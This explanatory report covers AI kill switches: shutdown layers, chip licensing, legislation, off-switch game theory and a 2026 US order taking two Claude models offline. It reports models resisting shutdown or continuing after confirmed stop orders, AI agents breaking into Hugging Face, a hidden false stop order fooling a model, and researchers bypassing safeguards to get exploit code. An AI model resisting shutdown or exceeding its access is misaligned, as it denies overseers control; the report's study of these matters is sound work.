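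### What the public thought

Evidence about public opinion in April is thin. *The Economist* wrote that resentment among voters was turning AI into a "political lightning-rod", but that is a magazine's judgement and does not show how many voters felt that way or what they wanted done. *Fortune* said in a May headline that much of MAGA, Trump's political movement, favoured AI regulation. But someone can favour regulation, such as a rule against fake videos of real people, without wanting officials to be able to switch a model off.

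In a poll that Politico published on 16 September, six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would "someday destroy humanity", and half thought that companies should pause its development (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026, *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*).

The poll was taken five months after Trump's remark, so it doesn't measure how people reacted to the remark. The poll also followed a summer of incidents in which AI agents misbehaved, including the July break-in at Hugging Face, so people may have been calmer in April.

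It also doesn't show that half the country wanted a kill switch, since a person could sensibly want a pause without a kill switch, or the reverse. A pause would stop companies from developing more powerful models, but people could keep using existing ones. A kill switch would stop a running model without preventing its maker from training another.

People who worry about AI do not necessarily support a shutdown power. Someone who thinks AI might destroy humanity could still oppose giving the power to Trump, or to any president, or could doubt that it would work against a system clever enough to be that dangerous. Someone who finds talk of extinction silly might still want a bank to be able to stop an agent that was emptying customers' accounts. To find out how many people agreed with Trump, a pollster would have had to ask about the switch itself and about who should hold it. Frazier and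 Klaassen complain that, as late as October, lawmakers had left it unclear who should hold the switch.

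## What an AI kill switch would switch off

An AI agent needs several things to keep working: a running session, permission to use other systems, servers that run the model, a copy of the weights, power and a network connection, and chips. Cutting off any of them could stop the agent. Different people control each one, and the choice of which to cut off greatly affects how fast the agent stops and how much else stops with it.

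Suppose a chain of garden centres uses an agent to order stock, and one night it starts ordering thousands of lawnmowers that nobody wants.

### From one session to every chip

The simplest remedy is to end the agent's session, the single run in which it is placing the orders. An employee can do this in seconds from a control panel without stopping anything else. MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch can work at this level, and Scribner quotes the company's promise that "The kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it." But ending a session doesn't stop programs the agent has already started. If it wrote a short script that orders more lawnmowers every hour, the script will keep ordering them without any AI.

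The garden centres could instead cancel the agent's credentials, which are the passwords, keys and accounts that let it act on other systems. Their supplier could also close the account, or their bank could block the payment card. The agent might keep running, but neither it nor its script could buy anything. Cutting off access usually takes minutes, although some systems issue temporary passes that still work for an hour or so after the account closes. Anyone who shares the login loses access too, so a company that lets its agent use the manager's account will lock out the manager. Cancelling credentials fails if the agent has a credential that nobody knows about, such as a second account it opened itself. Giella describes a House bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, under which a federal agency would write standards for tracking agents and revoking their access.

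The company that offers the model can go further and shut it down for everyone. This might take minutes on its own servers, and longer if several cloud companies also host the model. Every customer loses access, as Anthropic's customers did in June, but the company can switch the model back on once the danger has passed. Copies on other people's servers, such as those Anthropic had delivered to the Pentagon, keep running.

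Stopped servers can run the model again as long as somebody has the weights. To prevent that, the developer would have to delete every stored copy, which could take hours or days because engineers keep backups in several places to guard against accidents. The developer could then get the model back only by training it again. Few emergencies would call for deletion if the servers were already off. It makes most sense when the developer fears that someone will steal the weights or restart the model.

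A kill switch fails once someone other than the developer has a copy of the model. Qwen 3.8 27B, the open-weight model that Willison ran on his laptop, has about 27 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 54 gigabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in a little over seven minutes. While an investigator spends a day tracing one copy, its owner may make several more.

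The operator of a data centre, who is often not the AI company, can cut its network connection or its power. Cutting the network takes seconds and leaves the machines running but unable to reach anything outside. Cutting the power is harder because data centres have batteries and generators that start automatically when the grid fails. An electricity company couldn't stop the machines by itself, and someone on site would have to shut down the backup supply too. Every other customer in the building would lose service, perhaps including a hospital or an airline. The agent might still keep running, because cloud companies often set up their systems to move work to another site when one fails.

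Finally, a kill switch could be built into the chips. Their owner can already turn them off, but the switch would let somebody else do it, probably the manufacturer or a regulator. It would stop everything running on the chips, including work unrelated to the emergency. It would not affect chips made without it.

A company also needs to decide in advance who will act and what they need to know first. According to Scribner, OpenAI overhauled its procedures after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Staff who receive an alert must now pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This makes stopping the default, so an engineer who is still unsure after half an hour does not have to decide whether a suspicion is enough to act on. But by CrowdStrike's estimate, attackers could reach other machines in that time. OpenAI eventually wants "fully autonomous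 shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would remove the wait.

| What someone cuts off | Who can do it | How fast | What else stops | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent's session | Whoever runs the agent, or the company hosting the model | Seconds | Nothing | Scripts already running; a new session |
| Credentials and accounts | Whoever issued them, such as the supplier, the bank or the AI company | Minutes, sometimes an hour | Everything that shares the login | Credentials nobody knows about; new accounts |
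| The model's servers | The AI company and its cloud hosts | Minutes to hours | Every customer's use of the model | Copies on other people's servers |
| Every copy of the weights | Everyone who holds a copy | Hours or days for a closed model | The model, permanently | Stolen or published copies |
| A data centre's power or network | Its operator | Seconds for the network, longer for power | Every other customer in the building | Work that moves to another site |
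| Chips | The manufacturer or a regulator, if the chips need licences | Up to the length of a licence | Everything else on those chips | Older, foreign or altered chips |

### How chip licensing would work

The people who run the agent or host the model control most of these switches, so the switches are little use against an operator who wants the system to keep running. A government can send police to a data centre on its own territory, but not to one abroad. Chip licensing is meant to work against operators who refuse to cooperate, wherever their chips are.

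The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, set out a design in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). Each high-performance data-centre chip would contain a protected component, called a security module, that checks whether the chip's firmware (the basic software that controls it) is up to date. Where the rules required it, the module would also check for a valid operating licence. If either check failed, it would block the chip from working. The manufacturer or a regulator would issue the licences and renew them periodically. CNAS compares them with the product keys that unlock commercial software.

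In a typical scheme, the issuer writes a message naming one chip and an expiry date, and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. The module can check the signature but can't produce one, so the chip's owner can't forge a licence. The module also needs a clock that the owner can't set back, and it must refuse old firmware, or the owner could reinstall a version from before licensing began.

The issuer stops the chip by not renewing its licence. This doesn't require sending the chip a command, so the owner can't prevent the shutdown by unplugging the network cable. An honest owner can load a new licence from a memory stick, which is why *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) uses the term "offline licensing".

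The drawback of this design is delay, because a chip keeps running until its current licence expires. If each licence lasts for a period T and the issuer stops granting them at a random moment, the time left on the current licence is equally likely to be anything between zero and T. The chip therefore runs for another T/2 on average and T at most, which is 15 days on average and 30 days at most for a 30-day licence, or 12 hours on average and 24 hours at most for a one-day licence.

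The average understates how long it can take to stop a model. In a data centre with 1,000 chips whose 30-day licences run out on different days, about 33 chips would stop each day, so half would still be working after 15 days. If the model needs only eight chips, the operator could keep moving it to ones that still have a licence, and it would run until almost the last day. A training run that needs all 1,000 chips would be disrupted on the first day.

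Shorter licences stop chips sooner but make every user depend more on the issuer. If chips renew only when their licences run out, a two-day failure of the issuer's computers would stop about one chip in fifteen under 30-day licences and every chip under one-day licences.

The issuer could renew every 30-day licence halfway through, so that a failure shorter than 15 days would not stop any chips. But a chip would then keep running for at least 15 days after the issuer decided to stop renewing its licence, and for 22.5 days on average. Mark Nitzberg's suggestion of a message from the authorities every minute is the same scheme with a much shorter licence. It would stop a chip almost at once, but a two-minute fault would stop every chip.

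A licence also applies to a chip, and the issuer can't tell from it what the chip is running. To stop one model without stopping everything else, the issuer would need to know which chips that model was on. CNAS wanted a way to track who owns data-centre chips, with inspections where necessary.

CNAS mainly wanted to enforce export controls, so it focused more on smugglers than on rogue AI. It found that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA already had many of the necessary features, but that manufacturers had not generally designed these features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. It estimated that leading firms could make them secure enough in 18 months to four years. In the meantime, a firmware update could add an early form of licensing to exported chips. A later version might only ensure that tampering left permanent marks, which would be enough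 if inspectors could visit.

The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook, a set of American policy proposals, lists offline licensing as one of several ways to limit what a smuggled chip can do. It also suggests selling chips in fixed sets and restricting how fast data moves between them. These restrictions would make it harder to train a large model on the chips, but a small model already in use might run as before.

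### NVIDIA's objection

In the Future of Life Institute's call for hardware off-switches, Anthony Aguirre said AI chips have the same sort of security hardware that protects an iPhone owner's face data and lets the owner shut the phone down remotely. He argued that if his institute could build a prototype, NVIDIA could do it at scale. Wired (2024) described an earlier demonstration in which the institute and Mithril Security, a start-up, used an Intel processor's security module to restrict unauthorised use of a model. This is good evidence that the idea can work, but it doesn't show how long such a lock would hold out against a government laboratory.

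NVIDIA had already rejected the idea in August 2025. PC Gamer reports that China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips contained backdoors, or hidden ways for outsiders to get in. Some American lawmakers also wanted new controls on chips. David Reber, NVIDIA's chief security officer, responded to both in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. NVIDIA was hardly neutral because it had customers to reassure, but Reber's argument still deserves an answer on its merits.

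Reber wrote that a kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". NVIDIA's chips are in CT scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, and a flaw in the switch might let an attacker turn them off. A kill switch creates a single point of failure, which good security avoids by relying on several layers.

He also cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993. It came with a system for holding keys so that officials could decrypt messages, and researchers then found serious flaws in it.

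Supporters of chip licensing have a partial reply. CNAS would put the mechanism mainly on data-centre chips, which leaves out most scanners and cars, although a hospital may well depend on software in a data centre. It also argues that licensing needs neither secret monitoring nor a backdoor. The Clipper Chip was meant to let officials read private messages, whereas a licensing module can work without access to what the chip is computing. CNAS (2024) returned to the subject that December and cited Apple's Secure Enclave, the security module in iPhones and MacBooks, as a well-designed mechanism that protects the device's owner.

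Licensing is also harder to abuse than a remote off-command. Unless he found a flaw in the module, an attacker trying to stop a hospital's chips would have to block their licence renewals and wait for the existing licences to run out. With 30-day licences, the hospital might have time to notice.

The issuer would still be a single point of failure. A thief with its secret key could license any chip, which would make the switch useless. Someone who took control of the issuer could refuse renewals to a whole country.

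Reber also rejected the phone comparison, because finding or wiping a lost phone is an optional feature that the user controls. He likened a kill switch in a chip to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake, in case the dealer decides the buyer shouldn't be driving. He is right about the difference, and better engineering won't remove it, because a switch that the owner could disable would be no use when the owner was the problem. Supporters have to argue that some owners should not have full control of their chips, and say who should decide which owners those are.

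### Tracking chips without stopping them

By early December 2026, Congress was close to requiring companies to track exported AI chips, but not close to requiring chips that someone else could turn off. Reuters reported in 2025 that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, planned a bill to track chips and to keep them from starting up without a proper licence.

A bipartisan group introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The bill focused on tracking, but Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* notes that it left open the possibility of remote kill switches. The White House was also interested in tracking. In August 2025, Michael Kratsios, its science and technology director, told Bloomberg that officials were discussing software or physical changes to chips (Taipei Times, 2025).

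In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster later said that NVIDIA's own representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not confirm his account.

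The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism, which could be a signal from the chip or periodic on-site audits, has to show whether someone has diverted a chip to a forbidden destination. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that owners who know when an inspector is coming can move the evidence first. A kill switch that relied on audit records might therefore stop the wrong chips.

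In July, lawmakers moved to put the bill and two other measures into the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The other two would restrict sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. China's government called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the measures needed to join the package. Both chambers still had to pass the package.

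The same day, Jensen Huang of NVIDIA acknowledged to Scott's committee that people were smuggling computers with the company's chips into China. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) links Congress's new interest to a scandal over Huang himself. That Monday, NVIDIA had announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the chips for government audits.

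Foster still wants a switch. He told *MIT Technology Review* in November that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year. Under it, advanced chips would need a licence to operate and would have to pass a licence check before they could connect. That would be much closer to the CNAS proposal.

### A misbehaving customer and a foreign server

If a customer in Ohio pays an American AI company for access to its model and uses an agent to hack a payroll firm, the company can end the session in seconds, but the customer can start another. Closing his account is better because it stops all his agents at once and affects nobody else. He may open a new account under a false name, so the company may have to close several.

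Stopping the model for everyone would needlessly interrupt service for millions of other customers. Cutting off a data centre would disrupt even more people, and refusing to renew its chip licences would cause the same disruption weeks too late. The best switch in this case is closing the account, which the company can already do without new hardware. The payroll firm should also change any passwords the agent stole, because a script could keep using them after the account is closed.

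If the same man instead downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a rented server in a country that doesn't cooperate with American police, he controls the session. The developer has no account to close and can't reach his copy. By December 2026, he could have chosen Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the UK AI Security Institute found comparable to Mythos 5 at hacking.

The company that rents the attacker his server could cut him off within minutes. An official in Washington would first have to identify the company and then persuade it or its government to act. By then he could have copied the model to another server. The payroll firm can do more than Washington by canceling the stolen passwords and blocking traffic from his server, which would stop this attack for a while but leave the model running.

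Chip licensing might eventually stop him, if the server had licensed chips and the issuer knew which ones. But the chips would belong to the rental company, so refusing to renew their licences would also cut off its other customers. If licences lasted 30 days, he could have weeks to finish before they expired. He could also move to older chips, or to Chinese ones that no American issuer controls. A model small enough for a laptop might not need a data-centre chip. Licensing is more likely to work against the largest open-weight models, which need many advanced chips, than against a small model run by a patient criminal.

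Other governments have a similar problem with American models. In September 2026, the British government rejected calls for a kill switch, as Hale (2026) reported in *'You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences'*, whose full headline adds "created in the US". A British switch could cut off access in Britain to a model running in Virginia, but it could not turn the model off.

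### Gates's objection

On NBC's *Meet the Press* on 27 September 2026, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates dismissed much of the debate. He said AI systems had not yet reached the point where they "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down", and that the discussion "shows how nontechnical various people are". Giella reports that he wanted policymakers to focus on mandatory monitoring instead.

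Osmonbekov (2026), in *'A billion deaths'*, quotes Gates as calling AI "the most dangerous thing humans have ever gone near". Chen (2026) reported in *Bill Gates says it's 'completely irresponsible' for AI to not have safeguards* that Gates saw people with bad intentions as the more immediate danger. According to Slashdot's *Bill Gates Says an AI 'Kill Switch' Isn't Enough* (2026), he had cyberattacks and bioterrorism in mind.

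Gates is right that a kill switch is not enough against such people. Someone running a model on a foreign server doesn't need it to resist shutdown, because they don't intend to shut it down. But switches that work on hosted models are still worth having, because a company that can close a criminal's account in a minute is addressing the danger that worries Gates.

His remark about systems that can't be shut down is a better objection to putting switches in chips, which would be expensive and mainly help in emergencies that have not happened yet. The usual reply is that nobody can install such a switch during the emergency. CNAS argued in 2024 that governments should start early because the work would probably take years, and that once the features were in the chips, they "need not be used immediately". If manufacturers began in January 2027 and CNAS's estimate held, they would finish between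 the middle of 2028 and the start of 2031. Chips sold before then would stay in use for years. OpenAI's agents got into another company's computers in July 2026, so Gates's description of AI systems may no longer be accurate in 2031.

This is a good reason to begin the research but a weaker reason to put the switch in every chip now, because a flaw in the security module could let attackers in even if no government ever refused a licence. Users would face that risk as soon as they installed the chips, while the switch would help only in an emergency that server operators could not or would not stop.

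## Whether an AI system would let itself be switched off

The switches described so far work on a system that does nothing to protect itself. Gates thought people could still shut AI systems down, but researchers have worried for years about whether more capable systems would let them. The shutdown problem, as they call it, is how to build a system that does its job well without interfering with its off switch.

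### A reason to stay on

Suppose the chain of garden centres tells its ordering agent to keep the shelves full all summer. If an employee switches the agent off in June, it will order nothing in July and the shelves will empty. Staying on helps the agent carry out its instructions, even if it has no fear of death, and the same would be true if its task were writing software or playing chess. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Thornley adds that words like "want" can be shorthand for how such a system acts, so the argument does not depend on the system having a mind.

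Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues named this problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). They point out that it is easy to make a simple program stop with a button, but harder once a system is capable enough to consider disabling the button, persuading its programmers not to press it, or building a copy of itself without one. They wanted a system that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, builds other systems only if the button shuts them down too, and otherwise does its job.

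One fix is to reward the system for shutting down, but the right reward is hard to choose. Suppose the system expects to earn 7 points by carrying on. If shutting down earns it 3 points, it gains by blocking the shutdown button. If shutting down earns it 12, it gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. Only a reward of exactly 7 gives it no reason to do either.

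Soares and colleagues also doubted that penalties for deceiving people or blocking the button would work, because a system with a reason to resist would look for methods the penalties did not cover. They compared such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models a machine that tries to do what is good for a person but is unsure what that is. Given a possible action, the machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off.

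Let U be the action's value to the person, with switching off worth zero. Suppose the action is paying an invoice that is probably genuine, so that U is +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average. If the machine waits and the person always judges correctly, she allows the good payment and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 on average. The machine therefore does best by waiting and leaving her able to switch it off.

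The two extra points come from the bad payments she stops. In general, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], the average value after replacing every loss with zero. Deciding without her is worth max(E[U], 0), the plain average or zero, whichever is higher. Waiting is never worth less, because she can choose correctly in each case while the machine must make one choice for all of them. It is worth more whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad.

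This works only because her decision depends on whether the action is good. If lightning had a one in ten chance of stopping the machine while it waited, waiting would be worth 6.3, and the machine would do better to act immediately.

### How reliable the person has to be

If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the payment is good or bad, the good payments she allows contribute 9(1 − e) and the bad ones she allows by mistake contribute −2e. Waiting is then worth 9 − 11e. If she errs 10 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 7.9 and the machine still waits. Once e exceeds 2/11, about 18 per cent, waiting is worth less than 7 and the machine acts without asking.

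A "no" from an unreliable person is weak evidence. If she errs 10 per cent of the time, her "no" raises the probability that the payment is bad from 10 to 50 per cent, and paying anyway would lose 5 points on average. If she errs 20 per cent of the time, her "no" raises the probability only to about 31 per cent, and paying anyway would still gain a little on average.

Sometimes we would want a machine to ignore a person who tries to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later gives the machine's best choice for any beliefs it might hold and any pattern of human error.

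Even if the person never errs, the machine may misunderstand her. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant deciding whether to book its owner a hotel. The booking's value to her could be anything from −10 to 90, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. By the same arithmetic as before, the assistant would do better not to ask if it misunderstood more than about 1.2 per cent of her answers. It is 90 per cent sure that she would like the hotel, as the other machine was about the invoice, but it has less to lose from a mistake, so it gains less by asking.

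The machine may also have information that the person lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that such a machine may do best by not deferring, even to a perfectly rational person. For example, if the machine has proof that an invoice is genuine but can't show it to the person, she might sensibly stop a payment that she would have wanted had she seen the proof.

### How unsure the machine has to be

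A more confident machine has less reason to wait. If it were 99 per cent sure that the invoice was good, it would act without asking once the person's error rate passed about 2 per cent. If it were certain, it would act without asking if there were any chance that she might wrongly stop the payment. Designers can't solve this by making the machine as unsure as possible, because it would then be unable to tell which actions were worth proposing.

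The machine may also become more certain of what the person wants as it learns. In the off-switch game, it can learn this only from her decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what she wants from that source, and then decide for itself.

A more serious problem is that the machine may be uncertain about the wrong things. If a programmer enters the value of a bad payment as +20 instead of −20, the machine will count both outcomes as good. It may still be uncertain which one will occur, but an order to stop can't lead it to conclude that paying would be bad.

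In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) makes this objection with a similar game. In 10 per cent of cases, a programming error gives the machine the wrong goals, and in half of those the person loses 50 points. She can never gain more than 2 points, so she loses on average whatever orders she gives. Ordering a shutdown does not help, because the faulty machine ignores the order. If the programmers build in an override that forces the machine to obey, she can gain 0.9 points on average. But the override fails if the machine can avoid the situations in which it applies.

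Carey therefore wanted a small, separate shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that would work even if programmers had made large mistakes elsewhere. He also wanted the rest of the system to have no reason to remove it. He thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within the same framework, so his objection is to relying on uncertainty alone. The objection is strong for an emergency switch, because people are most likely to need one when another part of the system has already gone wrong.

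### Thornley's theorems and a reply

Thornley proved that the problem arises for a wider class of systems than Soares and colleagues had considered. He imagines an agent whose job is to discover facts. It prefers more facts to fewer, whether its run is short or long. If it is indifferent between a short run and a long run that each yield three facts, it must prefer a long run with four facts to the short run with three.

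If each run can produce from zero to five facts, there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. The agent can be indifferent between the two runs in at most six of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other, which can give it a reason to prevent or cause a shutdown.

Patience also makes an agent willing to give up more to avoid being switched off. An agent that would give up discovering 50 facts now to discover 101 later would also give up the 50 to stop someone from switching it off before it discovered the 101. Developers could train the agent not to block the off button, but it might learn to avoid only the methods they had thought of.

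Thornley's theorems apply to agents that meet certain conditions, and researchers could try to build agents that don't. One condition is that the agent can compare any two outcomes, judging one better or both equally good. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, so that they have no reason to sacrifice anything for a longer one.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this training makes agents less useful. Carissa Cullen and colleagues used it to train agents to collect coins in simple grid games. An agent that can extend a game from two moves to five learns to choose between the two lengths at random, however many more coins it could collect in the longer game. Whether the loss of usefulness is worth accepting depends on how likely agents trained in other ways are to resist shutdown.

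Thorstad also argues that Thornley's first theorem leaves out the effect of asking an agent to stop. His dog would rather eat something it has found on a walk, but drops it when he tells it to. An order to shut down likewise gives an agent evidence that continuing may be dangerous, and an agent that cares about what people want has a reason to obey.

This reasoning is much the same as in the off-switch game, so it works less well if the agent distrusts the person's judgement or has the wrong goals. Thorstad replies that an agent that doesn't always do what we want is very different from one so indifferent to us that it would cause a catastrophe after a clear warning. But he is arguing about threats to humanity's survival. An agent that kept making payments because it mistakenly thought they were authorised could do a bank great harm without being nearly so indifferent.

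### What the experiments show

In some experiments, AI models have resisted attempts to shut them down. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues report in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* that resistance varied greatly among the thirteen models they tested and depended on how the instructions were worded. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing instructions.

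In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, researchers at Google DeepMind doubted that this was evidence of a survival drive. When they told the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro that it must allow a shutdown, it complied at once in 84 per cent of 1,000 runs. When they made clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task, and explained how to do so, it complied every time, even when they said that a newer model would replace it. They concluded that the model had resisted because it was unsure which instruction took priority.

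A commenter on their post replied that the model had resisted because being off would stop it from finishing its task, and that this reasoning worries people because it applies to almost any task. A clear instruction can fix one case, but developers can't foresee every case. A defender of the result agreed about why the model resisted, but answered that goals people can set and overrule in plain words are much less dangerous than lasting goals that nobody gave the model.

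Thorstad adds that the models in Schlatter's study would have done no significant harm by carrying on, and that most of the resistance to clearer instructions came from one model, Grok 4.

Newer models usually stop when someone tells them to. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models by interrupting recorded software tasks with an order to stop and giving the models a way to check that the order was genuine. Across three sets of tasks, the models failed to comply in 0.8, 1.4 and 3.6 per cent of tests. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 11.7 per cent of tests on one set, while Fable 5 never exceeded 0.1 per cent on any set. Some models carried on even after confirming that the order was genuine, citing unfinished work.

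In one set of tests, Fable 5 always complied when it could check the order, but failed to comply 23 per cent of the time when it could not. However, models that stop readily can be easy to fool. When the researchers hid a false order in data that Gemini 3.1 Pro was reading, the model stopped in 26 of 32 cases. A criminal might use the same trick to stop an agent guarding a bank's network.

These tests began when the shutdown order arrived, so they can't show whether a model would try to stop people from giving one. The models were also working on tasks people had given them, and a model that had acquired its own goal in training might resist more.

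### Willingness and power

For the kind of switch Bartiromo asked about, whether an agent is willing to stop is a separate question from whether its operator can stop it. Thornley gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which doesn't know that people could switch it off and can't prevent it. Its willingness to stop therefore makes no difference. A company can also end an agent's session on its own servers without the agent's agreement, unless the agent can interfere or has already copied itself elsewhere.

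An agent can also agree to stop without everything stopping. Biyani and colleagues counted a model as complying when it chose the action for ending its work, but note that this does not show that the shutdown lasted. The operator still has to check that the agent and any scripts it started have stopped.

An AI agent's willingness to stop matters most when its operator cannot force it to. If a bank's agent reached a computer the bank did not control, an order to stop might still work if the agent obeyed it. But an agent sent into the bank by a hacker may be willing to stop when the hacker tells it to, and training it to be more obedient would not help the bank. The bank would have to cut off the agent's access or find someone who could shut down the servers it was running on.

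## The June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline

Eight weeks after Trump told Bartiromo that there should be a kill switch, an order from his government took two Claude models offline worldwide. No law let an official order an AI shutdown, but the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using the models, and Anthropic then turned them off for everyone. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) calls this the first time the US government had explicitly stepped in to limit the release of a frontier model.

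### Three days on the market

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that might help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

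Anthropic expected people to find some jailbreaks. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. Ordinary users complained that the model refused too much.

According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government several times that Fable was coming, and nobody objected. But the security agencies were already uneasy about who had access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model from April. They had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic cut off a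 telecoms company when the government asked it to, but the episode damaged trust. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch.

The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers got around Fable's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. They told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials sent him to Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

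Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A company source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Washington time and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat it did not describe. The Decoder instead reports that the 90-minute deadline came with the formal order that evening. Herrera and Nolan agree with Axios that the deadline came before the order.

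Anthropic received the order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm. By about 10 pm it had taken both models offline.

### What the letter ordered, and under which law

Lutnick told Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model, but did not tell it to switch anything off. He counted letting a foreigner use a model as an export, even if the foreigner was in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The requirement would last until the department changed or withdrew it. News Times (2026), carrying a Bloomberg report, adds that he threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed.

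Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. The department uses it to tell one company that it now needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Rozenshtein notes that the department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The government did not publish the letter, so lawyers at first had to guess which law it relied on. Bloomberg published a copy on 16 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, identifies two grounds:

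- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the detailed rules under that Act. It lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

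Lutnick did not rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind many American sanctions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that the Act would have been an even weaker legal basis for the order, partly because it exempts "informational materials".

There are two main legal objections to the letter. One is that the rule on military intelligence applies to particular countries, while the order covered every foreigner, so even a Canadian accountant needed a licence. Mayer Brown could find no precedent for this.

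The more basic objection is that using a model may not be an export. When a customer in Paris sends Fable a question, the answer crosses the Atlantic but the model weights stay on the server. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had told companies that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology or source code, was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to remote use, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

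The government might reply that access can amount to a transfer because of distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But the Harvard Law Review essay points out that the rules treat the version of a program that a computer runs differently from its source code. Giving that version to a foreigner in America is not a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

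Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that an individual answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a hacking tool. This would justify blocking such answers, but to justify barring foreigners from the whole model, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably block those answers.

Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Bullock's view seems more accurate for ordinary customers, who never receive the weights. The department had a better case for controlling access by Anthropic's foreign engineers, some of whom may handle the weights directly, but the company might also need those engineers to fix the problem.

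### Why a ban on foreigners stopped Americans too

For this purpose, a foreigner is roughly anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident. An AI company may know a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, but none of these shows citizenship. Location is unreliable because foreigners work in the United States on visas and Americans travel abroad. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

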